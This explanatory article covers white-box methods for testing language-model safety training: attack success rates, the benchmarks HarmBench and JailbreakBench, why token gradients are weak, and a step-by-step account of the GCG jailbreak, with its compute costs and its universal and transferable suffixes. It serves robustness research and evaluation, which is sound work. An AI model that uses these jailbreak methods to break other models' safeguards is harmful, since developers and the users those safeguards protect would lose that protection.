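# White-box methods for evaluating the adversarial robustness of language models, and what limits their efficiency

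## What does a white-box robustness evaluation measure?

A white-box robustness evaluation tests how well a language model's safety training holds up against inputs designed to defeat it. The evaluator has access to the model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and to every intermediate value it computes. The evaluator uses these to search for a text that makes the model do something its developer trained it not to do. Gradients guide the search by showing how a small change in each part of the input would raise or lower a chosen score. The method comes from image classification, where it was fast and fairly dependable by 2020, but it has worked much less well on text.

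### Tokens, safety training and refusal

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has a number, which the model first replaces with a vector called the token's embedding. Although vectors can vary smoothly, there is no token between token 500 and token 501. For each token in the vocabulary, the model outputs the probability that it comes next. To write an answer, the model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

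A model that has only learned to continue internet text follows instructions badly and reproduces the bias and profanity of its sources, so developers train it further. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual steps as instruction tuning, which trains the model on tasks phrased as instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback, which steers it towards answers that human raters prefer. After this, the model usually refuses harmful requests. The training lowers the probability of a harmful answer on the kinds of request it covered, but a different kind of input may raise it again, and one that does is called a jailbreak.

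### The worst case, and which way the bound runs

Robustness is a claim about the worst input, so average behaviour says little about it. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, write the general definition as

δ*(x) = max d( f(x), f(x̃) ), over all x̃ in C(x)

Here f is the model, x is a fixed input, C(x) is the set of altered inputs that the attacker may use, and d measures how far apart two outputs are. For refusals, the question becomes yes-or-no. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) poses it as a search for a prompt P, among all token sequences of any length, such that a judge accepts the model's answer to P as fulfilling a given harmful goal G. A model is robust on G if no such P exists.

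Evaluators can't check every P, and finding the exact maximum is NP-hard in most practical cases, according to Schwinn and colleagues. They therefore try to establish lower and upper bounds on it. An attack gives a lower bound by finding an input that does a certain amount of damage, since the maximum must be at least that high. The upper bound comes from a certificate, which is a mathematical proof that no allowed input does more than a given amount of damage. Certificates scale poorly even for image models, and the size of language models and the complexity of text make the problem worse, so in practice only the lower bound is available.

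The results are lopsided as a consequence. A prompt that works settles the matter for that goal, since the failure exists and anyone with the model can reproduce it. A search that comes back empty may mean that there was nothing to find, or that the search was weak, and the result looks the same either way. (Some papers speak of an upper bound on robustness, others of a lower bound on vulnerability. It is the same bound.)

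Carlini and colleagues showed that an attack can fail even when an adversarial input exists. They tested two automated text attacks of the time, ARCA and GBDA, letting each change up to 30 tokens to make a chat model emit a chosen toxic phrase of one to three tokens. With the adversarial tokens placed after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 61% of the time on a LLaMA chat model without explicit safety training and 8% of the time on Vicuna, a version with such training. GBDA succeeded 10% and 1% of the time. The low rates on Vicuna are weak evidence that it is safe, because the attacks also failed on test cases built so that brute force guaranteed an adversarial input existed. Both attacks are long out of date, but any new attack needs the same check before its failures are good evidence of robustness.

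### Levels of access

An evaluator with white-box access can read the model's weights and internal states and compute gradients through it, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Authors disagree about how to classify access between these two. *Addition by Subtraction* (2026) counts an attacker who sees output probabilities as black-box, while the leaderboard of Chao and colleagues lists such access separately. A separate class, grey-box access, makes more sense, because small increases in a probability can guide a search, whereas repeated refusals give it almost no information. An attacker with no access to the target can prepare an attack on another model (the surrogate) and hope that it transfers.

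Most users of commercial models have only black-box access. Schwinn and colleagues justify testing with more access by appealing to Kerckhoffs's principle from cryptography, which holds that a system's security should not depend on the secrecy of its design. When a model's weights are published, every attacker has white-box access. A white-box evaluator can also ignore the gradients and run a black-box attack, so the best possible white-box attack is at least as strong as the best possible black-box attack. But actual attacks are far from the best possible, and in practice a gradient-based attack may be weaker than a black-box one.

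### The quantities that evaluators report

The headline figure is the attack success rate (ASR). Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, define it for a set of N test cases x₁ to x_N aimed at a behaviour y, meaning one specified harmful request:

ASR = (1/N) · Σ c( f_T(xᵢ), y )

The model f writes T tokens in reply to each test case, and the judge c returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behaviour and 0 if not. With one test case per behaviour, the average of these scores over a set is the share of behaviours that the attack elicited.

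That figure depends on details that look trivial. Mazeika and colleagues found that the choice of T could shift ASR by up to 30% under the string-matching metrics of earlier papers, and fixed T at 512 tokens. *The Great Pretender* (2026) points to the number of repeated evaluations that a prompt must pass before it counts as a success. Raising that number from one to ten can sharply lower the reported ASR for the same attack, because prompts that passed once by luck drop out. It is therefore safest to treat 1 − ASR as an estimate relative to a fixed set of attacks and a fixed protocol, as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) does.

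One remedy is to run many attacks and keep the highest result. *SoK* (2025), a systematic comparison of prompt attacks and defences, reports a worst-case attack success rate (ASR), the maximum over all attacks compatible with the access available. It also reports that some models answered a harmful request in its plain form but did not give a harmful answer after an attack rewrote it. The rate was 20.3% for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. An attack can therefore have a low ASR because it garbles the request.

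The judge may be a rule or another model. Chao and colleagues tested judges on 300 examples against the majority label of three experts. A string-matching rule agreed with the majority on 56% of examples, and a prompted Llama-3-70B agreed on 90.7%. ASR is a valid lower bound only to the extent that the judge is right, because a false positive counts a failure that never happened.

During the search itself, attacks mostly optimise something simpler than the judge's verdict. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, choose a target text in which the model begins by agreeing to the request, and minimise the token-forcing loss

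L(x) = −log p( target | x )

where x is the attacked prompt and p multiplies up the probabilities of the target's tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a target has three tokens and the model assigns them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 in turn, p is 0.01 and L is about 4.6 (natural logarithm). As L falls, the model grows more likely to start by agreeing, and a model that has started to agree tends to carry on. The attraction is cost and smoothness: one forward pass gives the loss and one backward pass gives its gradient, whereas a judge must wait for a whole answer. Zou and colleagues minimise L by changing only an adversarial suffix, a short run of tokens after the request, with an algorithm they named Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which became the standard white-box attack.

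An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to interpret without the attack's compute budget. Running time depends on the hardware, so careful comparisons are based on floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual multiplications and additions that the attack performs. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) uses FLOPs as a proxy for the attacker's effort and notes that they leave out memory bandwidth, latency, and how much of the work can run in parallel.

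### The behaviour sets

Papers in this literature repeatedly use three collections of harmful requests. The GCG paper introduced AdvBench, which originally measured success by string matching, a test that mostly detects the absence of a refusal.

HarmBench is larger and more careful. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 510 behaviours: 200 standard ones, 100 requests for copyrighted text, 100 with a supporting context and 110 with an image. They reserved 410 for testing and left 100 for development, so that researchers don't tune attacks on the test set. An answer counts as a successful attack if the model plainly attempts the behaviour, even badly (code with errors still counts). This separates a model's willingness from its skill. To check whether the requests were worth refusing, one of the team searched Google for 20 sampled behaviours from each of several sets and found half of the AdvBench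 sample online, but none of the sample of HarmBench behaviours with context.

JailbreakBench has 100 harmful behaviours in ten categories. Of these behaviours, 18 come from AdvBench, 27 come from HarmBench and a related competition, and 55 are new. Chao and colleagues paired each behaviour with a harmless request on the same topic, because a model that refuses everything would otherwise get a perfect score.

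Schwinn and colleagues object to mixing different kinds of harm in such sets. Some developers never trained their models to withhold copyrighted text. When such a model reproduces a song lyric, an aggregate score counts a difference in policy as a robustness failure.

### What evaluators of image classifiers already had

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. The attacker wants any wrong class, and may change the picture only within a small norm ball, for instance by moving each pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness steps. The usual attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one update:

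x ← P( x + η · ∇L(x) )

L is the classifier's loss on the correct class, η is the step size, and P is the projection that returns the image to the ball whenever a step moves it outside. The sign is plus because the attacker wants to increase the loss. Each step takes one forward and one backward pass, and its result is already a valid image.

Even so, many published defences looked robust only because their developers had tested them with ineffective attacks. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) attributes part of this problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to its usual loss. When a classifier gives its answer a probability very close to 1, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero, so PGD fails and the classifier appears robust. Dividing the classifier's raw outputs by a constant restores the gradient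 without changing any of its decisions.

Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as a minimal test for any new defence. It is an ensemble of four attacks with nothing to tune. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that is unaffected by rescaling the model's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth, Square Attack, is a black-box random search that uses no gradients. An image counts as misclassified if any of the four attacks succeeds on it. This is stricter than reporting the result of the best single attack, because different attacks often succeed on different images. On 49 published deterministic models, Croce and Hein found lower accuracy under attack than the original papers had reported in all but one case. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for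 eight. One classifier had 89% accuracy against the PGD variant with the usual loss but 0% against the other. By the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the public leaderboard RobustBench listed AutoAttack results for more than 120 defences.

### Which of those conditions fail for language models

PGD and AutoAttack lean on a clear objective, a bounded perturbation and a differentiable input. Text takes away all three.

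Deciding whether a language model's answer is harmful takes judgement, whereas whether a classifier chose the wrong class is a matter of fact. Raters disagree about harm, and many answers fall between a refusal and a competent harmful reply. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that no formal loss function expresses "safety", so an attack optimises a stand-in, such as an agreeable opening to the reply.

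The norm ball has no accepted counterpart for text either. An attacker who wants a harmful answer need not keep the prompt close to an original, and researchers almost always allow any text. This makes it unclear what counts as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues observe that asking a model to repeat a harmful passage produces harmful output but reveals no new weakness. Evaluators also lose a useful check. In vision, an attack with an unlimited budget can replace the whole picture, so if it fails, the evaluation is faulty. Text attacks already have an unlimited choice of inputs and often fail anyway, so Schwinn and colleagues conclude that the check does not carry over directly.

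Text input is also discrete. A gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, and no tiny change turns one token into another. When Carlini and colleagues attacked models that accept images as well as text, they easily made the models produce harmful text by altering the image. Vague objectives cannot explain why this was easier than attacking through text, because the attacks sought the same sort of output. An image does give the attacker many more values to adjust than 30 tokens do, so the comparison does not perfectly isolate the effect of discreteness. Still, it suggests that the input makes the search harder, while vague objectives and missing bounds mainly make robustness harder to measure.

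Not everyone thinks the language problem is harder in principle. Rando and colleagues record the opposing view that preventing a behaviour in every context may be conceptually simpler than classifying every perturbed picture correctly. Schwinn and colleagues want to make the language task more like image classification. They suggest fine-tuning a model to withhold a key unless it receives a secret input, then testing whether attacks can extract the key. Because an input that extracts the key exists by construction, a failed attack proves that the attack is weak.

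### The problem as stated in 2024

*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar et al., 2024), a long agenda of open problems, contains the best-known statement of the difficulty. It accepts that gradients help, as GCG had shown, but judges white-box attacks on language models "much slower and less reliable than in the vision domain" and not significantly better than black-box ones. Its concern is that evaluators cannot test claims of robustness without efficient attacks that they can adapt to each new defence. It proposes two lines of work. The first relaxes the problem so that ordinary gradient methods apply, for example by optimising over embeddings constrained to stay close to real tokens. The second searches over the tokens directly and makes better use of the gradient.

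That was the position in April 2024, nine months after GCG was released. The claims about speed, reliability and the comparison with black-box attacks are separate, so later evidence may support some and not others.

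## Why is gradient search harder over text than over images?

An attack on an image can keep each change small, but an attack on text has to replace whole tokens. The gradient often gives a poor estimate of how such a large change will affect the loss.

### What the gradient estimates

To take a gradient with respect to a token, the evaluator writes the token as a one-hot vector, which has one entry for each token in the vocabulary, with 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. The model multiplies this vector by its embedding table to get the token's embedding. Everything after that is smooth, so one backward pass gives the derivative of the loss with respect to every entry, including those set to 0.

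Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, used these derivatives to estimate what a swap would do. Replacing token a with token b lowers entry a from 1 to 0 and raises entry b from 0 to 1. To first order, the loss therefore changes by

ΔL ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a = (e_b − e_a) · g

where e_a and e_b are the two embeddings and g is the gradient of the loss at e_a. One forward and one backward pass give this estimate for every token at every position, whereas exact values would take a separate forward pass for each possible swap.

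The formula keeps only the first-order term of a Taylor series and drops the terms that describe how the loss curves. For short steps, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving a step in an image cuts the error to about a quarter, and PGD can use steps as small as necessary. In text, the embedding table fixes the distance between tokens, and the attacker can't move part of the way. Over that distance, the dropped terms may outweigh the estimate, which then has the wrong size or even the wrong sign.

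### A five-token example

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose that a vocabulary has five tokens, that each embedding has two coordinates (u, v), and that the current token, "tea", sits at (0, 0). The attacker wants a low loss, and the loss is

L(u, v) = 4 − u + 0.5u² + 0.5v − 0.5v²

At "tea" the loss is 4 and the gradient is (−1, 0.5), so the estimated loss after a swap is 4 − u + 0.5v.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
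|---|---|---|---|
| cup | (0.5, 0) | 3.5 | 3.625 |
| milk | (1, 0) | 3 | 3.5 |
| rain | (3, 0) | 1 | 5.5 |
| stone | (0, 2) | 5 | 3 |

"Rain" is by far the best swap according to the gradient estimate, but it raises the loss from 4 to 5.5. The best swap is "stone", which has the worst estimate. The estimate is accurate only for "cup", the nearest token.

A small step towards "rain" does lower the loss. A thirtieth of the way there, at (0.1, 0), the estimated loss is 3.9 and the true loss is 3.905. An image attack could stop there and compute a new gradient, but a text attack can't because no token has that embedding.

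Checking the best-ranked swaps with forward passes corrects some of the errors in the gradient's ranking. An attacker who tests the top two, "rain" and "milk", will reject "rain" and take "milk", which lowers the loss to 3.5. To find "stone", the attacker would have to test all four swaps, so using the gradient would not save any forward passes.

### The number of possible suffixes

A vocabulary of V tokens allows Vⁿ possible suffixes of n tokens. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes of 20 tokens, a common starting length for GCG. Llama-3 has 128,256 tokens, which raises the figure to about 10¹⁰². Changing just one token in a 20-token Llama-2 suffix gives about 640,000 alternatives, and each needs its own forward pass if the attacker wants the exact loss.

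The size of the search space alone doesn't explain the difficulty. A 32 by 32 pixel colour image has 3,072 brightness values, and if each can move up or down by up to 8 steps, there are around 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible images. PGD still works in a space this large because its gradient remains informative over the distance of each step.

### Early methods, from HotFlip to ARCA

Ebrahimi and colleagues built HotFlip for classifiers that read text one character at a time. To make several changes, HotFlip recomputes the gradient after each one, because each change alters the effect of the next. It also uses beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once. When allowed to change up to 10% of characters, it made a news classifier give a wrong answer with at least 90% confidence on more than 90% of texts. When it changed whole words instead, it produced adversarial examples for only 2% of the sentences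 that a sentiment classifier had got right. Most of that drop probably comes from the rules that Ebrahimi and colleagues imposed to preserve meaning, such as allowing only near-synonyms, so it is weak evidence about the gradient.

Jailbreak searches usually drop such rules. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) also dropped them in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, where they looked for a short string that would cause the same error on any input. They ranked possible swaps using the gradient averaged over a batch of examples, then chose among the best-ranked swaps using the true loss. Three added words cut a sentiment model's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. They also tried projected gradient descent, but it converged more slowly than the swap search.

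*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) turned this into a two-step routine. It uses the gradient to shortlist k tokens for one position, then runs k forward passes to measure each token's true score and keeps the best. The method was meant to test the knowledge stored in language models, not to attack them, but GCG later used the same combination of gradient shortlisting and forward-pass scoring.

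Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (*Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, 2021) introduced GBDA, which avoids swapping tokens during the search. It uses ordinary gradient descent to adjust a table of probabilities for each token at each position, then draws real text from the table. GBDA lowered the accuracy of BERT, an early language model, to 2.5% on a news-classification task, compared with 10.6% for the strongest black-box attack the paper cited. It belongs to a family of methods called continuous relaxations, which have their own problems.

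An attack on a classifier only has to produce a wrong label. In *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023) tried the harder task of finding a prompt that makes GPT-2 produce one exact phrase. Their method, ARCA, follows AutoPrompt's routine but averages the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens instead of taking one gradient at the current token. They conjectured that the average describes the loss better over long distances. On three-token toxic phrases that some method had produced in at least one run, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%. Because the target phrase was fixed, Jones and colleagues attribute the whole gain over AutoPrompt to the averaging. If they are right, AutoPrompt missed about half of its possible successes because of error in its gradient estimate.

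### A test with known solutions

Those percentages exclude phrases that no method could produce, though working prompts may have existed for some of them. The brute-force test by Carlini and colleagues avoids this problem by starting from prompts known to work.

Carlini and colleagues took short passages from Wikipedia and placed many different token sequences in front of each one, trying every possible sequence when feasible and a random million otherwise. GPT-2 then predicted the next token. For some passages the prediction hardly ever changes. "Barack", for example, is almost always followed by "Obama", but an earlier open bracket might make the model close the bracket instead. They took the rarest prediction, with a frequency of about one in a million, as the target and tested whether an attack could find any sequence that produced it. Because brute force had already found such a sequence,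 an attack's failure could not be explained by the lack of a solution.

The attacker controlled 2, 5, 10 or 20 tokens. With 2 tokens, ARCA passed 11.1% of the tests and GBDA passed 3.1%. With 20 tokens, which allow many more possible solutions, the rates rose to 30.6% and 9.5%.

The targets were harmless, and the test was harder than the setting ARCA was designed for, because a passage separated the attacker's tokens from the output. ARCA was designed to control the text right up to the output. Jailbreaks may also be more common than one in a million. But GPT-2 is small and has no safety training, so Carlini and colleagues expected attacks that failed on it to do no better on larger, safety-trained models. They tested only ARCA and GBDA, and GCG came out the following month. Their image attacks, by contrast, all succeeded within 500 steps of PGD.

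### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

Better algorithms might close this gap, unless the problem is inherently too hard. In *Functional Homotopy*, Wang, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) proved that finding the best input to a language model is NP-hard if one assumes nothing about the model. A fast algorithm for an NP-hard problem would give fast algorithms for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe no such algorithm exists.

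The proof starts from 3SAT, a standard NP-hard problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "X₁ or not X₂ or X₃", and the problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies all of them. Wang and colleagues build a small neural network that checks the formula:

1. Each variable becomes an input xᵢ, equal to 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not Xᵢ" becomes 1 − xᵢ.
2. Each clause adds up its three terms. The clause above gives x₁ + (1 − x₂) + x₃, which is 0 if the clause fails and at least 1 if it holds.
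3. The function s(t) = max(t, 0) − max(t − 1, 0) cuts any sum above 1 down to 1, so each clause contributes exactly 0 or 1.
4. The output f is minus the total. With k clauses, f reaches −k only if every clause holds.

Finding the lowest value of f therefore determines whether the formula has a solution. A language model, as generally defined, could contain such a network, with f setting the score of one output token. An algorithm that found the best prompt for every possible model would also solve 3SAT.

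The result rules out a fast attack that always finds the best input on every model, assuming, as most people do, that NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms. It doesn't establish how hard a typical trained model is to attack, because the proof uses weights chosen to encode a formula rather than weights learned in training. An attacker also rarely needs the best suffix, since any suffix that gets a harmful answer will do, and there may be many. NP-hardness also concerns how the work grows with problem size, so it can't be used to estimate the computation needed to find 20 tokens for one particular model.

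The theorem also doesn't explain why gradient search is harder over text than over images, since most practical robustness problems are NP-hard to solve exactly and PGD still works well on image classifiers. It does suggest that a good attack has to exploit something particular about real models.

### How much the gradient helps in practice

Wang and colleagues also measured how well the gradient ranks candidate tokens. For each of 20 harmful requests from AdvBench, they tried every token in the vocabulary at four suffix positions and ranked the tokens at each position by true loss. They compared this ranking with the gradient's, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top. The gradient scored between 0.503 and 0.517 on four models, compared with about 0.50 for a random ranking. They cite earlier work in which the corresponding score for image models is typically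 above 0.90.

They conclude that token gradients offer only a marginal improvement over random choice. That is true of the ranking over the whole vocabulary, but an attack needs only a few good tokens somewhere on its shortlist, since forward passes weed out the rest. Their own attack results show a larger benefit. They compared GCG with a version that picks its candidate swaps at random, on 200 requests:

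| Attack success rate | Llama-2, 500 steps | Llama-2, 1,000 steps | Llama-3, 500 steps | Llama-3, 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 53.5% | 63.5% | 44.5% | 59.0% |
| Random swaps | 28.0% | 37.5% | 33.5% | 47.0% |

GCG is clearly ahead at equal steps, but each of its steps takes 85% longer, so 500 GCG steps take about as long as 900 random ones. With equal time, GCG still leads on Llama-2, succeeding on 53.5% of requests against at most 37.5%, while the two methods are about level on Llama-3. On Mistral and Vicuna, which have weaker safety training, both methods succeeded on at least 98.5% of requests within 500 steps, so the gradient made little difference.

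Wang and colleagues' functional homotopy method uses the fact that a model's weights, unlike its inputs, can change smoothly. It first fine-tunes the model to weaken its safety training, saving copies along the way. It then attacks a weak copy, uses the resulting suffix as the starting point for attacking a stronger copy, and repeats this until it reaches the original model. Neighbouring copies differ only slightly, so a suffix that works on one is usually close to a suffix that works on the next. The fine-tuning takes about 20 minutes and is done once for all requests, while 1,000 attack steps on a single request take about an hour.

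Using random swaps and no token gradients, this method reached success rates of 99.5% on Llama-2 and 76.5% on Llama-3 within 1,000 steps. The Llama-2 result serves as a known-solution test on a safety-trained model, because it shows that GCG missed an existing working suffix for at least 36% of the requests. (Elsewhere the paper gives GCG's rate on Llama-2 as 69.5%, which would make the share at least 30%.) When Wang and colleagues replaced the random swaps with GCG's gradient-guided ones, the rates barely changed, to 99.0% and 77.5%, so a good starting point helped far more than the gradient on these two models.

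## How does Greedy Coordinate Gradient work, and what does a run cost?

GCG is a modified version of AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues mainly changed where the search looks for token swaps, which was enough to make it work on models with safety training. One run with the original settings takes roughly as much computation as generating 86,000 ordinary answers.

### The algorithm

The attacker fixes a request and a target text, and changes only the suffix. For the request "explain how to bake bread", the target would be "Sure, here is how to bake bread". The attacker searches for the suffix with the lowest token-forcing loss, L(x) = −log p( target | x ).

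Zou and colleagues chose a target that repeats the request. They did not use a complete harmful answer because a request has many acceptable answers, and a target that spells out one of them is useless for any other request. Targeting only the word "Sure" would be too loose, because a suffix telling the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely.

With the original settings, the search runs as follows:

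1. Start with a placeholder suffix of 20 tokens, such as a row of exclamation marks.
2. Run one forward and one backward pass to get the gradient of L with respect to the one-hot vector at every suffix position.
3. At each position, shortlist the k = 256 tokens with the most negative gradient entries. These are the swaps with the lowest estimated loss.
4. Build B = 512 candidates. Each is a copy of the current suffix in which one randomly chosen position receives a random token from that position's shortlist.
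5. Run a forward pass on each candidate to find its true loss.
6. Make the candidate with the lowest true loss the new suffix and go back to step 2. Stop after 500 rounds.

The shortlists hold 20 × 256 = 5,120 of the roughly 640,000 possible swaps on Llama-2, and each round tests about a tenth of those shortlisted. GCG samples uniformly from each shortlist, so the 200th-ranked token is as likely to enter the batch as the first, which helps when the gradient ranks tokens poorly.

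Step 6 compares the candidates only with each other, so if all 512 are worse than the current suffix, the search still moves to the best of them and the loss goes up. The attacker therefore keeps a record of every round and uses the best suffix at the end. Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, a widely used implementation, does this automatically. By default, it also discards any candidate whose text would be split into different tokens when tokenized again, because the attack may then fail when someone types it in.

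GCG uses the same number of forward passes as AutoPrompt but spreads them over the whole suffix, whereas AutoPrompt uses them all on one position picked in advance. A likely reason this helps is that some positions have no good swap at a given moment, and AutoPrompt wastes a round whenever it picks one of them.

### The original success rates

Zou and colleagues tested the methods on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama-2-Chat. In the easier test, the attacker had to find a suffix that made the model attempt a harmful request. In the harder one, the attacker controlled the whole user prompt and had to make the model output an exact harmful string, averaging 16 tokens.

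| Success rate, 2023 | Exact string, Vicuna | Exact string, Llama-2 | Single request, Vicuna | Single request, Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |

These figures are historical, since both models are long out of date. In these tests, GCG's change to AutoPrompt made a large difference only when the target was hard to reach. On single requests to Vicuna, the two methods performed almost equally well.

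GCG's success rate on Llama-2 depends heavily on the test. Mazeika and colleagues measured 31.8% on the same 7-billion-parameter model, using their own set of behaviours and a stricter judge.

### Counting the FLOPs

A forward pass costs about

C ≈ 2 · N · L FLOPs

where N is the number of parameters and L is now the number of tokens, not the loss. The 2 is there because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token. *Risk Under Pressure* uses this approximation and counts a backward pass as two forward passes.

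The next figures are calculations from the formula, not measurements. For a model with 7 billion parameters and a sequence of 100 tokens, including the request, suffix and target, one forward pass takes 2 × 7 × 10⁹ × 100 = 1.4 × 10¹² FLOPs.

| Part of the work | Amount | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring candidates | 512 × 500 = 256,000 forward passes | 3.58 × 10¹⁷ |
| Computing gradients | 500 forward and 500 backward passes | 0.02 × 10¹⁷ |
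| Whole run | | 3.6 × 10¹⁷ |
| For comparison, one 300-token answer | 300 tokens | 4.2 × 10¹² |

Scoring candidates takes more than 99% of the total compute, because each round scores 512 candidates and the gradient takes only as much compute as scoring three. *Risk Under Pressure* found that even with only 128 candidates per round, raising or lowering its estimate of the gradient's compute by a third changed the total for a round by about 1% on large models.

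Computing the gradient more efficiently would therefore save almost no FLOPs. To reduce a run's compute, an attacker has to score fewer candidates, take fewer steps or use less compute per forward pass, and most of the faster variants of GCG do one of these.

Running time can differ from what the FLOP count suggests. In the *Functional Homotopy* experiments, a GCG step took 85% longer than a step with random swaps, although the FLOP count for the original settings predicts a difference below 1%. A smaller batch of candidates would explain part of the gap, and so would overhead, since a GPU runs hundreds of short forward passes in parallel more efficiently than one backward pass. But in *FlashRT*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2026) timed nanoGCG on long documents and found that forward passes took most of the time, as the FLOP count suggests.

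### Memory and running time

The gradient step accounts for under 1% of the computation, but its memory use tends to determine how large a GPU the evaluator needs. To run a model backwards, the GPU has to keep the intermediate values from the forward pass, and in the *FlashRT* measurements a backward pass needed two to four times the memory of a forward pass. An evaluator who runs short of memory can score the 512 candidates in smaller groups, which takes somewhat longer, but the backward pass for a single prompt is harder to split up.

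Published figures for GCG's memory use vary. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (2023) gives 72 GB for GCG with its default settings, while *TAO-Attack* (2026) gives a peak of 33 GB for a variant called I-GCG. The gap could be due to different target models and different numbers of candidates evaluated on the GPU at once. By comparison, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at two bytes per parameter.

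Smaller GPUs limit which models an evaluator can attack. *SECA* (2025), a study of prompts that cause false answers, used four GPUs with 24.5 GB of memory each, which limited its GCG runs to models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It also used 32 candidates per step instead of 512.

Long inputs make everything worse. Wang, Yin and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction inside a document that the model reads. With a document of 32,000 tokens, nanoGCG needed 264.1 GB, more than three times the 72 GB figure above. By the formula, a forward pass over 32,000 tokens also costs 320 times as much as one over 100 tokens. The true factor is higher because the formula leaves out the part of the model that compares tokens with each other, whose cost grows with the square of the length. (Software can avoid recomputing the text before the suffix, which wins some of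 this back.)

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* reports that a default GCG run takes 1.8 hours on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU. *SmoothLLM* (2023), which proposes a defence against jailbreaks, reports about two hours per prompt on A100 and A6000 GPUs. I-GCG takes 5.7 seconds per step, or about 48 minutes for 500 steps. At 1.8 hours per behaviour, running all 100 JailbreakBench behaviours against one model with one random seed would take seven and a half days on one A100.

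### Spreading the cost over many requests

Everything so far concerns one suffix for one request. Zou and colleagues also looked for universal suffixes, which work on many requests, including ones the search never used. The changes to the algorithm are small:

1. Begin with a single training request.
2. At each step, compute a gradient for every request now in use, scale the gradients to a common size, and add them up to make the shortlists.
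3. Score each candidate on every request in use, and keep the candidate with the lowest total loss.
4. When the suffix works on all of these requests, bring in the next one.

Zou and colleagues found that adding requests one at a time worked better than starting with all of them.

A step with m requests in use takes m times as much compute as a step with one. If all 25 training requests were in use for all 500 steps, the run would take 25 × 3.6 × 10¹⁷ = 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The actual total is lower because the search adds requests gradually, so a universal suffix takes at most as much compute per training request as separate runs do. Reusing the finished suffix saves compute, since trying it on a new request requires generating only one answer, which takes about 4 × 10¹² FLOPs. Spread over the 25 training requests and 100 new ones, the upper bound of 9 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs comes to 7.2 × 10¹⁶ per request,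 a fifth of what a separate run takes.

On Llama-2, a universal suffix succeeded on 88% of its training requests and 84% of new ones, while suffixes optimized for individual requests succeeded on 56%, even though each had to work for only one request. The sets of requests were different, but a gap of at least 28 percentage points suggests that many of the individual searches failed even though a working suffix existed. The universal search had up to 25 times as much computation, which may explain its advantage. Summing gradients over many requests may also cancel some of their error, as averaging seems to do in ARCA. On Vicuna, both approaches succeeded almost every time.

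An evaluator can add up losses over several models in the same way, provided that the models share a vocabulary. To find suffixes that would transfer to commercial models, Zou and colleagues used two sizes of Vicuna and two of Guanaco in one run. These models had about 40 billion parameters between them, so scoring each candidate took nearly six times as much computation as on a 7-billion-parameter model. Counting a request as a success if any of several suffixes worked, they reached success rates of 86.6% on GPT-3.5, 46.9% on GPT-4 and 2.1% on Claude 2. They suspected that GPT-3.5 was easy to attack because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Transfer improved during the first half of the search and then declined while the loss on the four models kept falling, a sign that the suffix was becoming too specialised.

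Mazeika and colleagues found another way to share the computation when they used GCG to train a model to resist attacks. A full search at each training step would have been far too slow, so they kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them gradually as the model changed. At each training step, they ran five GCG steps on each of eight attacks. Over 500 training steps, they ran 20,000 GCG steps, as many as in 40 ordinary runs. After this training, GCG succeeded on 5.9% of behaviours.

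### The 2025 re-examination

In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran GCG on three models newer than those in the original paper, with 0.5, 1 and 20 billion parameters. They used AdvBench and harmful coding requests that GPT-4o wrote, and averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds.

The answers were scored by prefix matching and by a semantic judge, GPT-4o. Despite its name, prefix matching is the usual string-matching test for refusal phrases anywhere in the answer. GPT-4o decided whether the answer gave meaningful help with something harmful.

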